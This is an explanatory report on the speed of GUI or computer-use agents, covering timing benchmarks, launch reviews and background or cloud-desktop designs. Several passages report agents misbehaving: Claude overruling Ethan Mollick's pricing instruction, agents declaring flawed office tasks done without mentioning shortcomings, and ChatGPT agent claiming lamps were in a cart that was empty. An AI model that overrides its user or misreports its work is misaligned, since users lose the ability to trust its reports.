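# Running slow GUI agents in the background and in parallel

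## What are GUI agents, and how long do they keep people waiting?

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through the windows, buttons and text fields of its graphical user interface. Many developers call it a computer-use agent. It receives pictures of the screen and sends back clicks and keystrokes. Because it uses the same interface as a person, it can operate programs that other software can't connect to directly, such as an old expenses portal or a desktop photo editor. Early examples were OpenAI's Operator, Google's Project Mariner and the computer-use feature of Anthropic's Claude models.

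Early GUI agents were slow, often much slower than their users would have been, and users complained. Since 2025, several products have run the agent on a computer in a data centre or in a window behind the user's own, so that the user can do other work or start several tasks at once. How much this helps depends on how long the agents take and why.

### One small task, step by step

In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a spreadsheet task to show how a GUI agent works. The sheet lists what an office spent on paper, ink and tape in May and June. The June total is missing, and the agent is told to fill it in and save.

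The program that runs the agent takes a screenshot and sends it to the AI model with the instruction. The model reads 130, 52 and 18 from the screenshot, adds them, and responds with a click on the empty cell, 210 pixels across and 237 down. The program performs the click and takes another screenshot. The model responds with the keystrokes for 200, followed by Enter. The next screenshot shows 200 in the cell and the word "Saved" at the top of the window, and the model ends the task.

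One round of screenshot, decision and action is a step. A survey of the field, *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), distinguishes the time for one such round from the time between the start of a task and its success or failure. The longer of these is the running time, and a simple product gives a good estimate of it:

running time ≈ number of steps × time per step

This is only an estimate, because steps differ in length. Most of a step usually goes to the model reading the screenshot and working out what to do, and a smaller part goes to waiting for the software to respond. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a timing study from Carnegie Mellon University, found that two widely used test systems pause for two seconds after every action to give a menu or dialog time to open. The researchers built a version without the pause, which returned screenshots within 30 milliseconds. The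 average task then took 99 seconds instead of 89.5, because the model kept receiving pictures of a screen that had not changed yet and had to ask for new ones.

### The first timings, from 2025

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) was the first detailed study of how long each part of a GUI agent's work takes. It used OSWorld, a set of 369 short tasks on a real desktop with programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the photo editor GIMP. Until then, developers had mostly compared agents by how many of these tasks they got right. Abhyankar and colleagues ran Agent S2, the leading open-source agent of the time, on 37 of the tasks with a limit of 50 steps each, and timed every part of every step. For comparison, two graduate students worked out by hand the fewest actions that each of the 369 tasks needs, then performed them to check that they worked.

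An agent took 12 minutes to set two paragraphs to double spacing. The researchers estimate that a typical computer user would need under 30 seconds. In another task, the agent successfully created a user account with access to a single folder, but it used all 50 steps and took more than 40 minutes.

Calls to the large language model, first to plan an action and then to judge whether it had worked, took up 75 to 94% of the running time, depending on the application. Taking screenshots and moving the mouse accounted for a few per cent. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the agent sent the model the full history of the task, including earlier screenshots, at every step. In their slides for the machine-learning conference MLSys 2026, Abhyankar and colleagues put a typical step at 20 to 30 seconds. At that pace, the 12 minutes spent on line spacing would amount to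 24 to 36 steps.

Many of those steps were unnecessary. The 2025 paper found that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the students' sequences, and the 2026 version of *OSWorld-Human* raised the range to between 2.7 and 4.3 times. In tasks that failed after 50 or more steps, 66% of the steps were part of loops in which the agent clicked in the wrong place, recognized the mistake, then repeated the same plan and the same wrong click.

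These figures describe the models of early 2025. They still help explain why products were designed the way they were, but they are a bad guide to how long users wait now.

### Running times in late 2026

The best measurements of how long recent agents take come from Aggarwal and colleagues, who ran every agent on the same kind of virtual machine. They timed each run from when the agent received its instruction until it quit or reached its limit. They used 50 short tasks from OSWorld, chosen so that the results track those for the larger set, and 52 long tasks from OSWorld's successor.

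That successor, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, an expense claim, the agent has to follow a tutorial, work through an outdated reimbursement portal, find the right amount among messy receipts and trace the order through an email account and a bank account. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent also has to find a contradiction in the records and ask the user about it. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld.

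The table shows the averages that Aggarwal and colleagues measured for four agents, including failed attempts. The last column is running time divided by number of steps. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Agent (reasoning effort) | Tasks | Score | Steps | Running time | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | short | 89.6% | 6.5 | 1.7 min | 15 |
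| Claude Opus 5 (low) | short | 87.6% | 14.0 | 1.4 min | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | short | 91.6% | 16.6 | 2.1 min | 8 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | short | 89.6% | 11.7 | 7.4 min | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | long | 75.0% | 51.3 | 15 min | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | long | 52.1% | 146.5 | 23 min | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | long | 35.3% | 127.0 | 23 min | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | long | 28.5% | 66.4 | 80 min | 73 |

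On short tasks, the quickest good agents are now about as fast as people. The published human reference for OSWorld is 112 seconds per task, with a 72% success rate. GPT-6 Astra at low effort, which is not in the table, averaged 89.5 seconds and scored 90.8%. The comparison is loose because the human figures cover all 369 original tasks and the agent's cover only 50, but the two times are far closer than 12 minutes against 30 seconds. The choice of agent also matters. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, matches the score of GPT-6 Astra (high) on the short tasks but takes more than four times as long.

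The December test by Artificial Analysis gave similar results for office work. It has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and the agents see only screenshots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all score 98%, losing most of the remaining points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Time varies far more than accuracy, from about 1.5 minutes per task for Astra to 7.8 for Opus 5.5 and an hour for a weaker model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Artificial Analysis calculated these times by dividing the amount of text each model produced by its output speed, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting a wait. People who leave an agent alone may also miss its mistakes, because in 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no shortcoming.

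Estimates of how long a user should expect to wait for a long task differ. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI reports roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, down from roughly 75 for the previous model. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 15 minutes for Astra at high effort and 21 at the highest setting they tried. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI simulated its times and used only tasks that run without internet access. For long tasks like these, 15 to 40 minutes seems a fair expectation for the fastest agent, and most others take longer.

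Long tasks also go wrong more often. OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. The partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent satisfies, while the strict score counts only tasks in which it satisfies every one, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. Since then Claude Fable 5.1 has reached 77.9% and 41.7%, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard, although Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Simular's agent Sai has 73.0% and 28.25%. The best agents therefore satisfy around three quarters of a task's checkpoints on average, but miss at least one checkpoint in more than half of the tasks.

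### Slow steps and long tasks

An agent can keep its user waiting because each step is slow or because the task needs many steps. In 2025 both were true, even for trivial jobs. The table separates the two causes. GPT-6 Astra at high effort spent 15 seconds per step on the short tasks and 18 on the long ones, so the long tasks took nine times as long mainly because they needed eight times as many steps.

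Faster models help only with slow steps. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, produces output up to 30% faster than the previous version, and an optional fast mode speeds up generation by up to 2.5 times, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI sells a mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs at up to twice the normal speed for twice the price. Even if an entire 40-minute task ran 2.5 times as fast, the user would still wait 16 minutes. The actual wait would be longer, because web pages and applications load no faster than before.

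Agents can also take fewer steps. An agent that clicks a field, types a word and presses Enter from one screenshot uses one step where an older agent used three. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed GPT-6 Astra only one action per step, its average time on the short tasks rose from 127 to 183 seconds, with no change in its score. In one of their spreadsheet tasks, cleaning up a column of film titles, the same agent took seven steps and 97 seconds on one attempt. On another, it applied a single formula to all the rows at once and took two steps and 40 seconds.

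More reasoning can also save steps. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that did not work.

However, grouping actions has a limit. An agent cannot click a button in a window that has not opened, or use an email that has not arrived. The task itself requires some steps to happen in order, and a task like the expense claim has many of them.

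Even an agent fast enough to get through most of a 1.6-hour job in 15 minutes leaves the user with 15 minutes to fill. This kind of waiting will continue even after the slow models that first made people impatient are gone.

### Where the agent works, and what the user does meanwhile

Four terms describe ways of dealing with the wait. In **foreground execution**, the agent uses the same screen, pointer or browser as the user. In **background execution**, it works without taking up the user's screen, pointer or keyboard. In **asynchronous use**, the user hands over a task, leaves, and comes back when it is done or when the agent needs an answer. In **parallel execution**, several agent tasks run at the same time for one user.

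"Background" describes where an agent works and "asynchronous" describes what the user does while it runs, though people often treat them as the same thing. A user can start a foreground agent and go to lunch, or watch every click of an agent on a remote machine. Running agents in parallel nearly always means running them in the background, since two agents cannot share one pointer.

Running time is the elapsed time from when a person gives the agent a task to when the agent finishes it. It differs from attention time, which is the time the person spends instructing the agent, answering its questions, watching it and reviewing the result.

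An agent might need 15 minutes to file an expense claim that takes the user two minutes to explain and three minutes to check. In the foreground, the agent moves the user's own pointer for those 15 minutes. The user can watch, which brings the attention time to 20 minutes, or walk away and do without the computer. In the background, the agent still needs 15 minutes, but the user can write a letter on the same machine in the meantime, so the attention time is five minutes. A second claim could run alongside the first, although the user would have to explain and check that one too.

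The running time stays the same only while the agent can work without help. In the OSWorld 2.0 version of the claim, the records contradict each other and the agent has to ask the user which is right. If the user is in a meeting by then, the running time increases until the meeting ends. Some agents can shorten that delay. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it waits for the user on consequential decisions.

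## How did users react to slow agents from 2024 to 2026?

People complained about speed from the first launch onwards. Some early testers coped by starting a task and doing something else while it ran. According to their reviews, how well this worked depended more on how often the agent needed help than on how long it took.

### Anthropic's computer use, October 2024

Anthropic released its computer-use feature to developers as a public beta in October 2024. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* warned that the feature was "slow and often error-prone".

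Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access, described using Claude in *When you give a Claude a mouse*, a post on the newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked for a spreadsheet containing a high-school lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*, linked to US curriculum standards. Claude used a remote desktop to download the book, look up other lesson plans and the standards, and fill in and revise the spreadsheet. Mollick walked away from his computer while Claude worked, since "the system is quite slow". OpenAI began recommending this kind of asynchronous use to customers nine months later.

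A second test went less smoothly. Mollick told Claude to win Paperclip Clicker, a browser game about making and selling paperclips, and it made more than 100 moves without asking a question. But it had miscalculated its profits, so it kept the price too low. When Mollick told it to raise the price, Claude did so, then made the same mistake again and overruled his instruction. The error took several more attempts to fix. Mollick was impressed that the agent could work for nearly an hour without interruption, but worried that a single error could waste so much of that time when agents "aren't fast or cheap".

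Other reactions ranged from enthusiasm to irritation. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's agentic computer use is giving people superpowers* quotes a user who called the feature "truly AGI". It also reports that Alex Albert, an Anthropic employee, had Claude download a dataset, train a classifier on it and display the results in five minutes. Claude had a command line for that job, so the result is weak evidence of how fast it could click. Indie Hackers' *If Your Computer Could Think for Itself* quotes an unnamed Reddit user who found the agent so slow and expensive that "I might as well do it myself".

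### Operator, January 2025

OpenAI's Operator used a browser running in one of the company's data centres, and at first only subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan could use it. Because Operator did not use their screens, users could in principle leave as soon as they had typed the instruction.

One Reddit user, quoted by Futurism, called Operator "simply too slow" and was "shocked" by its pace. Casey Newton spent an afternoon with Operator for Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* and had one seemingly opposite experience. Operator found some well-rated walking tours in London in about a minute, and Newton "could have easily left the browser tab" while it worked.

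The walking tours were an easy case, though. OpenAI itself suggested the task, and it involved no login and no decisions. Newton's other tests went worse:

- Operator took eight minutes over Mollick's *Gatsby* lesson plan. The free version of ChatGPT produced one just as good in less time.
- Asked to buy groceries, it started searching for milk in Des Moines, Iowa, although Newton lives in San Francisco. Newton had to take over, log in and pick the store. Getting six bananas, some seltzer and a package of raspberries into the cart took 15 minutes.
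- Finding the price of an Uber to the airport took five minutes, which Newton put at four minutes and 50 seconds longer than checking on a phone.

Newton concluded that Operator was "significantly slower, more frustrating, and more expensive" than doing the tasks oneself. (Newton discloses that a partner works at Anthropic, a competitor.) Much of the five-minute Uber test required Newton's attention. Newton gave Operator an email address, then a phone number, then a code from a text message, and watched it retype each one. Operator was already running in the background on a remote machine, but this saved Newton almost no time.

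Other early users had similarly mixed results, according to The Decoder's *Early users put OpenAI's ChatGPT Operator to the test with real-world tasks*. One asked Operator for the contact details of 50 financial YouTubers and gave up after 20 minutes, when it had listed only 18 people, with the wrong details. Alex Volkov, who tested Operator for 40 minutes, liked that it could handle several tasks at once but noticed problems with how long they took. Chris Koerner had it message people selling pianos on Facebook Marketplace and offer to collect them for $200. It needed some help at first, then continued on its own and logged its messages in a spreadsheet.

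The most favourable early review came from the media company Every, which had advance access. In *We Tried OpenAI's New Agent*, Dan Shipper and Alex Duffy write that Operator, when it works, can do 15 to 20 minutes of clicking for the user. Their longest test, on the history of Spotify's yearly listening summaries, ran for more than 20 minutes, and they had to nudge the agent back on track several times. They still saw the long run as a strength, because agents a year earlier often went wrong within seconds.

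### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with Deep Research, a tool that reads many web pages and writes a long report. This time the company presented waiting as a normal part of using the product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) promised a phone notification when a task was done. Users could also pause a task that was taking too long, ask for a progress summary, or stop it and keep the partial results.

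OpenAI's staff said much the same in interviews. Yash Kumar, the product lead, told The Verge that the team cared more about "optimizing for hard tasks" than about latency, and that users weren't meant to sit and watch. Isa Fulford, the research lead, said that even if the agent took half an hour, it was "quite a big speed-up" over doing the work yourself, and that users could "kick something off in the background and then come back to it".

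Casey Chu, who also worked on the agent, described the intended customer as "someone who's willing to wait 30 minutes for a detailed report" in *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, a podcast episode by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. One run had lasted 28 minutes and another an hour, and Chu expected tasks to get longer. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI engineers demo ChatGPT Agent handling multi-step tasks* (2025) summarizes an interview in which Kumar and Fulford treated long runs as a feature and expected them to eventually last several days.

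Fulford's comparison only works for jobs that would take a person longer than half an hour. Many reviewers tried much smaller tasks, often ordering pizza or its ingredients. In Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT Agent to order a pizza to my house*, the order took 15 to 20 minutes, which the reviewer thought was slow compared with ordering manually. CNET's Imad Khan, in *I Had ChatGPT Order Me a Pizza. This Could Change Everything*, was delighted with an order that took only six minutes. In Android Authority's *Welcome to dystopia* (2025), the agent filled Calvin Wankhede's Walmart cart with pizza ingredients within four minutes, with Wankhede stepping in once to get past a bot check.

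The Verge's reviewer had a worse time. The agent took 50 minutes to find five vintage-style lamps on the shopping site Etsy, then reported that it had put them in the reviewer's cart, but the cart was empty. The agent had used its own browser, without the reviewer's login, so any lamps it had added were on a machine the reviewer couldn't reach. In another test, the reviewer left the tab while the agent looked for flowers, as Kumar recommended, and the conversation was gone when the reviewer came back.

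Reviewers were happier with slow agents on longer jobs. Wankhede asked an agent to list used Honda Fits near Toronto from Facebook Marketplace, watched for a few minutes, then went for a coffee. Ten minutes later the agent was still clicking through the listings. It ended up listing two to three dozen cars, with mileage, price and notes on the sellers' descriptions. Wankhede thought a person could go through the listings faster, but also that making such a list by hand would take at least a couple of hours. Wankhede called being able to walk away "the main value proposition".

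Every's *Vibe Check* (2025) reports an even better result, in which ChatGPT agent took about 15 minutes to go through 1,300 customer emails and many forum posts and write a 2,000-word report on the most common complaints. That is clearly faster than a person reading them, but the agent can also read email through a direct connection to Gmail, so it may have done much of this work without clicking on anything.

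In *ChatGPT Agent*, Timothy B. Lee (2025) found the new agent much better than Operator. In his grocery test, Operator had put 13 of 16 items in the cart a month earlier, and the new agent eventually managed 15. But it first worked for six minutes and then gave up because a safety monitor had blocked the store's login page. It continued after Lee replied with one sentence, but a user who had left for an hour would have come back to an empty cart.

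Lee also doubted that a flawless version would attract many grocery shoppers, because the agent can't know which peanut butter someone likes or whether they would take a generic brand to save a dollar, and explaining these preferences takes more effort than choosing the items. Leon Furze, who writes about AI in education, was harsher and concluded that OpenAI had released the product "to be first" and not because it worked. The quotation comes from *OpenAI's Agent Hits Production Reality*, a page by TinyFish, which sells web automation.

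### Atlas and the desktop agents, October 2025 to August 2026

OpenAI's next product put the agent into a browser that the user also works in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* said that the agent was now faster and could draw on the user's browsing context. *The ChatGPT Atlas browser still feels like Googling with extra steps* reported that the agent took ten minutes to add three Amazon items based on the reviewer's recent browsing. Perplexity's rival browser, Comet, took about two minutes, which the reviewer found "still not blazing fast". On some sensitive sites, such as those of banks, Atlas users couldn't leave the agent unattended, because it paused to make sure they were watching.

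Agents that operate the user's own desktop programs became available to more people on 23 March 2026, when Anthropic began letting Pro and Max subscribers give Claude control of their Macs. *Claude Computer Use Honest Review* found that Claude could open an app or find a file, but often failed at longer, multi-step tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet, turning the results into a presentation and emailing it.

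On 16 April OpenAI added computer use to the desktop app for Codex, its coding agent. Codex had its own cursor and worked in the background on a Mac. *Codex App Computer Use* (2026) contrasts this with Claude, which needed either a separate virtual display or the user's own screen. Cua, which makes software for computer-use agents, had explored the same idea earlier and dropped it, but it released an open-source version six days after OpenAI's announcement. In May, the developer of another open-source version argued in *Open Codex Computer Use* (2026) that agents "should not have to steal the user's foreground mouse and keyboard".

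The improvement depended on the user's operating system. *Three ways Codex can use a computer* (June 2026) notes that Codex took over the active desktop on Windows. Its author calls computer use the most powerful of the three ways "and usually the slowest", and recommends a narrower tool wherever one can finish the job.

Complaints about speed continued through the summer. In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) called agents "unreliable, slow and expensive" and said it was easier to do the work oneself. Steelman is a start-up developing a different kind of agent, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing existing ones. It cites OSWorld 2.0 results as evidence, but the best strict score on that benchmark has since roughly doubled. In August, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI brings Computer Use to ChatGPT* (2026), summarizing a Business Insider article, reported that agents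 were still slow at replying to emails and using social feeds.

Some users were enthusiastic by then. *On computer use* (2026), also from August, describes watching something on a home media server that was too old to convert the video properly. A Windows PC in the same home had a graphics card that could do it. Setting up one machine to convert video for the other would normally have meant working out how, but the author just asked an agent to do it. The post concludes, "Computer use has made machines delegable". It doesn't mention how long the agent took. Reviewers who ordered pizza had timed the agent against something they could already do quickly, whereas this author was comparing it with a job that would have needed some research first.

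### Which complaints can background execution answer?

Most of these complaints are that the agent is slower than doing the task oneself, needs supervision, takes over the pointer or browser, or stops to ask for input. Running the agent in the background fully solves only the pointer and browser problem.

Google heard a similar complaint from testers of Project Mariner, which originally worked in the user's own browser. Operator and ChatGPT agent ran on another computer and never took over anyone's pointer, but reviewers complained that the agents had no access to their logins, addresses and shopping carts. Newton wrote that Operator "can use a web browser, but it cannot use your web browser". A background agent on the user's own machine can avoid both problems.

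Running an agent in the background makes its slowness matter less, but only for some tasks. Wankhede had coffee while the agent read car listings, so he lost nothing by waiting. But a person can check a price on a phone in ten seconds, which is about as long as it takes to type the instruction, so delegating the task saves no time even if the agent needs no attention afterwards. The newest agents are about as fast as people on short desktop tasks, which weakens the complaint about slowness, but it still holds for tiny jobs.

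The need for supervision is harder to remove. People watched agents to catch mistakes. Running an agent in the background lets them stop watching, but the agent makes just as many mistakes, so they have no new reason to trust the result. Wankhede had to step in when ChatGPT agent got stuck in endless loops, which would have continued if nobody had been watching.

Running an agent in the background can make its questions more of a nuisance, since a user who has left takes longer to answer them. Futurism complained that Operator's confirmation prompts before orders and emails undermined the idea of walking away. A notification shortens the delay but still interrupts whatever else the user is doing. Asking less often is only a partial fix. The Reddit user who found Operator too slow was also annoyed that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". Many of the interruptions in the 2025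 reviews came from logins and bot checks, and an agent that works where the user is already logged in should encounter fewer of those.

### What did ordinary users do?

A launch review is good evidence that a particular task took 50 minutes or that a cart was empty, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens to other people. Reviewers usually test a product for a few hours or days, on tasks that make a good story, and some get early access from the company. They also tend to watch the screen because they have to describe it, while a customer with other work to do might start the agent and leave. Forum posts come from people who felt strongly enough to write, and journalists quote the most striking lines.

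Usage figures cover far more people but don't explain why they stayed or left. The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the effort, that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch, or about 11% of ChatGPT's paying weekly users, and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of all weekly ChatGPT users, or 68 million people, would use the agent, at a time when only 35 million were paying.

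According to The Information's source, the main reason for this drop was that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that uses a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that problems with speed, reliability and security "didn't help". Some of the four million were probably only curious. The figures are consistent with slowness driving people away, but also with most users running out of things to ask for.

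Numbers from 2026 are higher and even harder to interpret. Codex grew from 5 million weekly users at the end of May to roughly 8 million by mid-July, according to figures from OpenAI executives cited by The Next Web (2026). More than a million of them used it for work outside software, but Codex is mainly a coding tool, and the counts don't separate out people who let it operate a screen. Shopifreaks reports that more than 600,000 organizations had tried Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, by May, but that figure doesn't show how many kept using it.

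The most direct evidence that slow agents make people want to do other things comes from a small study of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent works in a separate browser. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use the system for an hour each. Participants ran three tasks at once (putting a pizza in an online cart, collecting tuna recipes, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes), then chose a task of their own. Eight of the 12 said they wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and return to review the result. The researchers attribute this largely to latency, which they call "a major pain point".

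The sample was small, and all 12 participants worked for a large technology company and already knew about agents. The researchers also set up the tasks to encourage multitasking, which may have given some participants the idea. But they counted remarks that people made while working or in an interview afterwards, so the other four didn't necessarily disagree.

Nine participants expected to use such an agent mainly for gathering information, which they could check when they came back. One of them said that checking would be hard at scale. In the same sessions, people who reviewed the agent's work often missed its errors.

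## How does an agent work on a cloud desktop while its user does something else?

A cloud desktop is a computer on the AI provider's servers that the agent has to itself. It is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a larger one. It has its own screen, pointer and browser, but nobody sees the screen unless they ask to. Some products provide only a remote browser, which works similarly but can't open desktop programs.

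The agent takes screenshots of the virtual screen and clicks on it, following the same steps as on any other computer. The user's own computer only has to send the instruction and display the result, so the user can use it for other things while the agent works.

### A flight booking from start to finish

Google's browser agent, Project Mariner, worked this way for its last year. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* includes a sample request for a flight from San Francisco to Singapore the following Friday.

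The user typed the request on Mariner's web page and clicked a button to start. Mariner opened the airline search on a virtual machine. The web page showed a live view of that machine's screen and a written list of what the agent had done on each site. The live view only displayed the remote screen, so the user could watch it or go back to other work while the agent compared flights.

An agent still needs the user's help to get very far with a booking. When Mariner needed an answer, such as which of two departure times to choose, it paused and listed the task under "Needs attention". The user opened the task and typed a reply, and Mariner resumed by itself.

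When a task needed a password or card number, Mariner could ask the user to control the remote browser directly instead of just replying. The user's clicks and keystrokes then went to the virtual machine, much as a technician's do when repairing someone's computer from another office. Afterward, the user handed control back and the agent continued. Users could also take over without being asked, or pause or cancel the task.

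When the agent finished, the user could read the result or play back the agent's steps. Playback also worked during a task, so someone who came back after ten minutes could see what they had missed and then return to the live view. Playback showed a blank screen for any part in which the user had taken over.

The weak point of this design for users who are busy elsewhere is that the agent pauses when it needs their input. Mariner's users found out that a task was waiting by checking the list on the Mariner page. If Mariner asked for a card number two minutes after a user left, and the user checked the list an hour after leaving, the task had waited 58 minutes.

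### Why Mariner left the user's browser

The first version of Mariner, which Google gave to a group of testers in December 2024, was a Chrome extension that operated the tester's own browser instead of one on a virtual machine. It could type, scroll and click only in the active tab. According to BGR, that tab had to stay open and in focus for the agent to work.

This was inconvenient because Mariner was slow. In a video that Google released at the launch, the agent took close to 12 minutes to look up the contact details of four outdoor companies, as Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* pointed out. It was doing the task for Jaclyn Konzelmann, who oversaw computer-use agents at Google Labs, the company's experimental division. During that time, she could watch the browser but not use it for anything else.

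Google's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* presents the active-tab rule as a safety measure, an example of "keeping humans in the loop" while the company studied the risks of agents. BGR's reviewer approved of the rule because it kept Mariner from browsing in the background without the user's knowledge.

In Sequoia Capital's early 2025 podcast episode *How Google Labs is Pushing the Frontier of AI Applications*, Josh Woodward, who ran Google Labs, gave a more practical reason for the extension. It was quick to build, and Google went from the idea to a product in people's hands in 84 days. Woodward was already talking about running a practically unlimited number of these agents in the background.

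The two reasons are compatible, since the rush to release something explains why Mariner worked in the user's browser, and the safety argument explains why it stayed in the visible tab. But Woodward's remarks suggest that Google never meant that restriction to be permanent.

Konzelmann said in Sequoia Capital's *Google I/O Afterparty*, recorded a week after Google's developer conference in May 2025, that testers at first loved watching Mariner take control of the mouse, click, scroll and type. As they kept using it, the feedback became "Can I please use my browser again?" because they had work to do. Konzelmann called this one of the big motivations for moving Mariner to virtual machines.

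The new version came out at that conference, five months after the first. Users gave it tasks through a web page, and it could work on up to ten at once. Only adults in the United States who subscribed to Google's $250-a-month AI Ultra plan could use it, according to Android Authority's *You can finally try Google's AI tool that controls your Chrome browser* (2025).

Konzelmann described coming back from an errand with several things to do, giving Mariner three of them, and returning to a document. Part of the appeal was no longer having to keep those tasks in mind. This anecdote comes from the person in charge of the product, who didn't mention how the tasks turned out.

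The move also changed what people wanted to see. Konzelmann thought that users watched the agent at first because doing so was fun and made them comfortable with how it worked. Later they preferred to hand over a task and verify it at the end. The first version had saved the whole conversation, which could get long, and testers asked for a summary of what the agent had done.

In December, users had to keep Mariner's tab in front of them. By May, they no longer had to watch it, but Google still told them to supervise it closely on important tasks and on sites with sensitive data. A user running ten tasks at once probably could not follow that advice.

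### What the remote machine doesn't know

An agent in the user's browser starts with the user's open pages, logins and half-filled shopping carts, but a new virtual machine has none of these. Google tried to restore some of this context with a companion extension that let Mariner see which tabs the user had open.

In Konzelmann's example, a user reading a chicken recipe asks Mariner to add the ingredients to a cart on Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and selects the tab with the recipe. Mariner then visits the same recipe site on the virtual machine, reads the ingredients and adds them to the cart.

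The agent therefore opens its own copy of the page, which is fine for a public recipe. If the page requires a login, the remote browser must be logged in too. Anything that exists only in the user's tab, such as a partly completed form, may be missing from the agent's copy.

The agent also can't reach files stored only on the user's computer. In one of Google's demonstrations, Mariner found a family goulash recipe in the user's Google Drive and then added the missing ingredients to a cart on Instacart. This works because Drive is online and the agent can reach it once logged in. If the recipe were in a folder on a laptop, the user would have to upload it first.

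Mariner's users could also teach it a task by recording a browser window while they did the task and explained it aloud. Mariner turned the recording into a list of steps, which the user could edit and then run on a virtual machine. Details that might change between runs, such as a link, became variables. Google's chief executive calls this method "teach and repeat" and says the agent learns plans for similar tasks (Pichai, 2025, *Google I/O 2025*). Because the user has to do the whole task once, the method saves time only on tasks that come up again.

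### Who holds the login?

Logins are harder to pass on than recipes. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small file that identifies them on later visits. The cookie is on the user's own computer, so the remote browser isn't logged in.

From its launch in January 2025, OpenAI's Operator used a remote browser, where the user had to log in again. OpenAI trained it to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI promised that Operator would not collect or take screenshots of anything the user entered during a takeover.

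This keeps the password from the agent, but logging in leaves the site's cookie in the remote browser. The agent can then use the account, as intended, once it has control again. The user is therefore still trusting OpenAI's machine with the account.

A login cookie may stay in the cloud browser after a task ends. Operator seems to have allowed this, since it had a button that deleted all browsing data and logged the user out of every site. Gemini Agent, one of Mariner's successors, saves data from its remote browser for future sessions "for convenience", according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. Users can delete the data at any time. Google may also delete it automatically to protect their privacy, in which case they may have to sign in again.

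If the provider keeps the user's login, the next task can run without a pause, but a machine that the user doesn't control has lasting access to the account. Deleting the login means the agent stops at the first page until the user is there to log in again.

In *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google asks users of its newer agent, Gemini Spark, to take control of the browser and enter passwords and similar details on the web page itself. It advises against typing them into the chat, which some users will be tempted to do to avoid the takeover.

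Another approach is to give the agent its own account. *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) reports that Google announced work agents in October 2026 that will have their own Gmail accounts. In principle, a user could share a few files with such an account, as they would with a colleague, without sharing their own login. This is less useful for shopping, because addresses, orders and saved cards are in the user's own accounts.

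### When the preparation takes longer than the work

A cloud desktop adds work before the task begins. The provider has to find a free machine and start a browser, and the user may have to supply tabs, files and logins. Much of this setup takes about as long for a small task as for a large one.

Suppose the preparation takes two minutes in total. A 40-minute task would take 42 minutes, and few users would notice. But the fastest agents now finish short desktop tasks in about 90 seconds, so the preparation would take longer than the work. With faster models, preparation takes up a larger share of the total time, because they shorten only the work.

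Logging in can have the same effect. It took up much of Casey Newton's five-minute Uber test with Operator, and an agent in a browser that was already logged in could have skipped it.

Bot checks add further delays. A new browser in a data centre has no browsing history, and its network address belongs to a server company instead of a home or an office. Many sites that try to block bots treat both as warning signs. The user's everyday browser looks far more normal, even when an agent is operating it. A remote agent can therefore get a CAPTCHA that the user would not have seen, and then has to call the user back to solve it.

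Running the machines also costs the provider money, because each additional task needs another browser or virtual machine and more computation by the AI model. Google offered Mariner's ten simultaneous tasks only when it had enough capacity, and it limits how many requests users can make to Gemini Agent each day and how many tasks the agent can run at once. Operator's users could start a second task by opening a new conversation. OpenAI's example was ordering an enamel mug on Etsy while booking a campsite.

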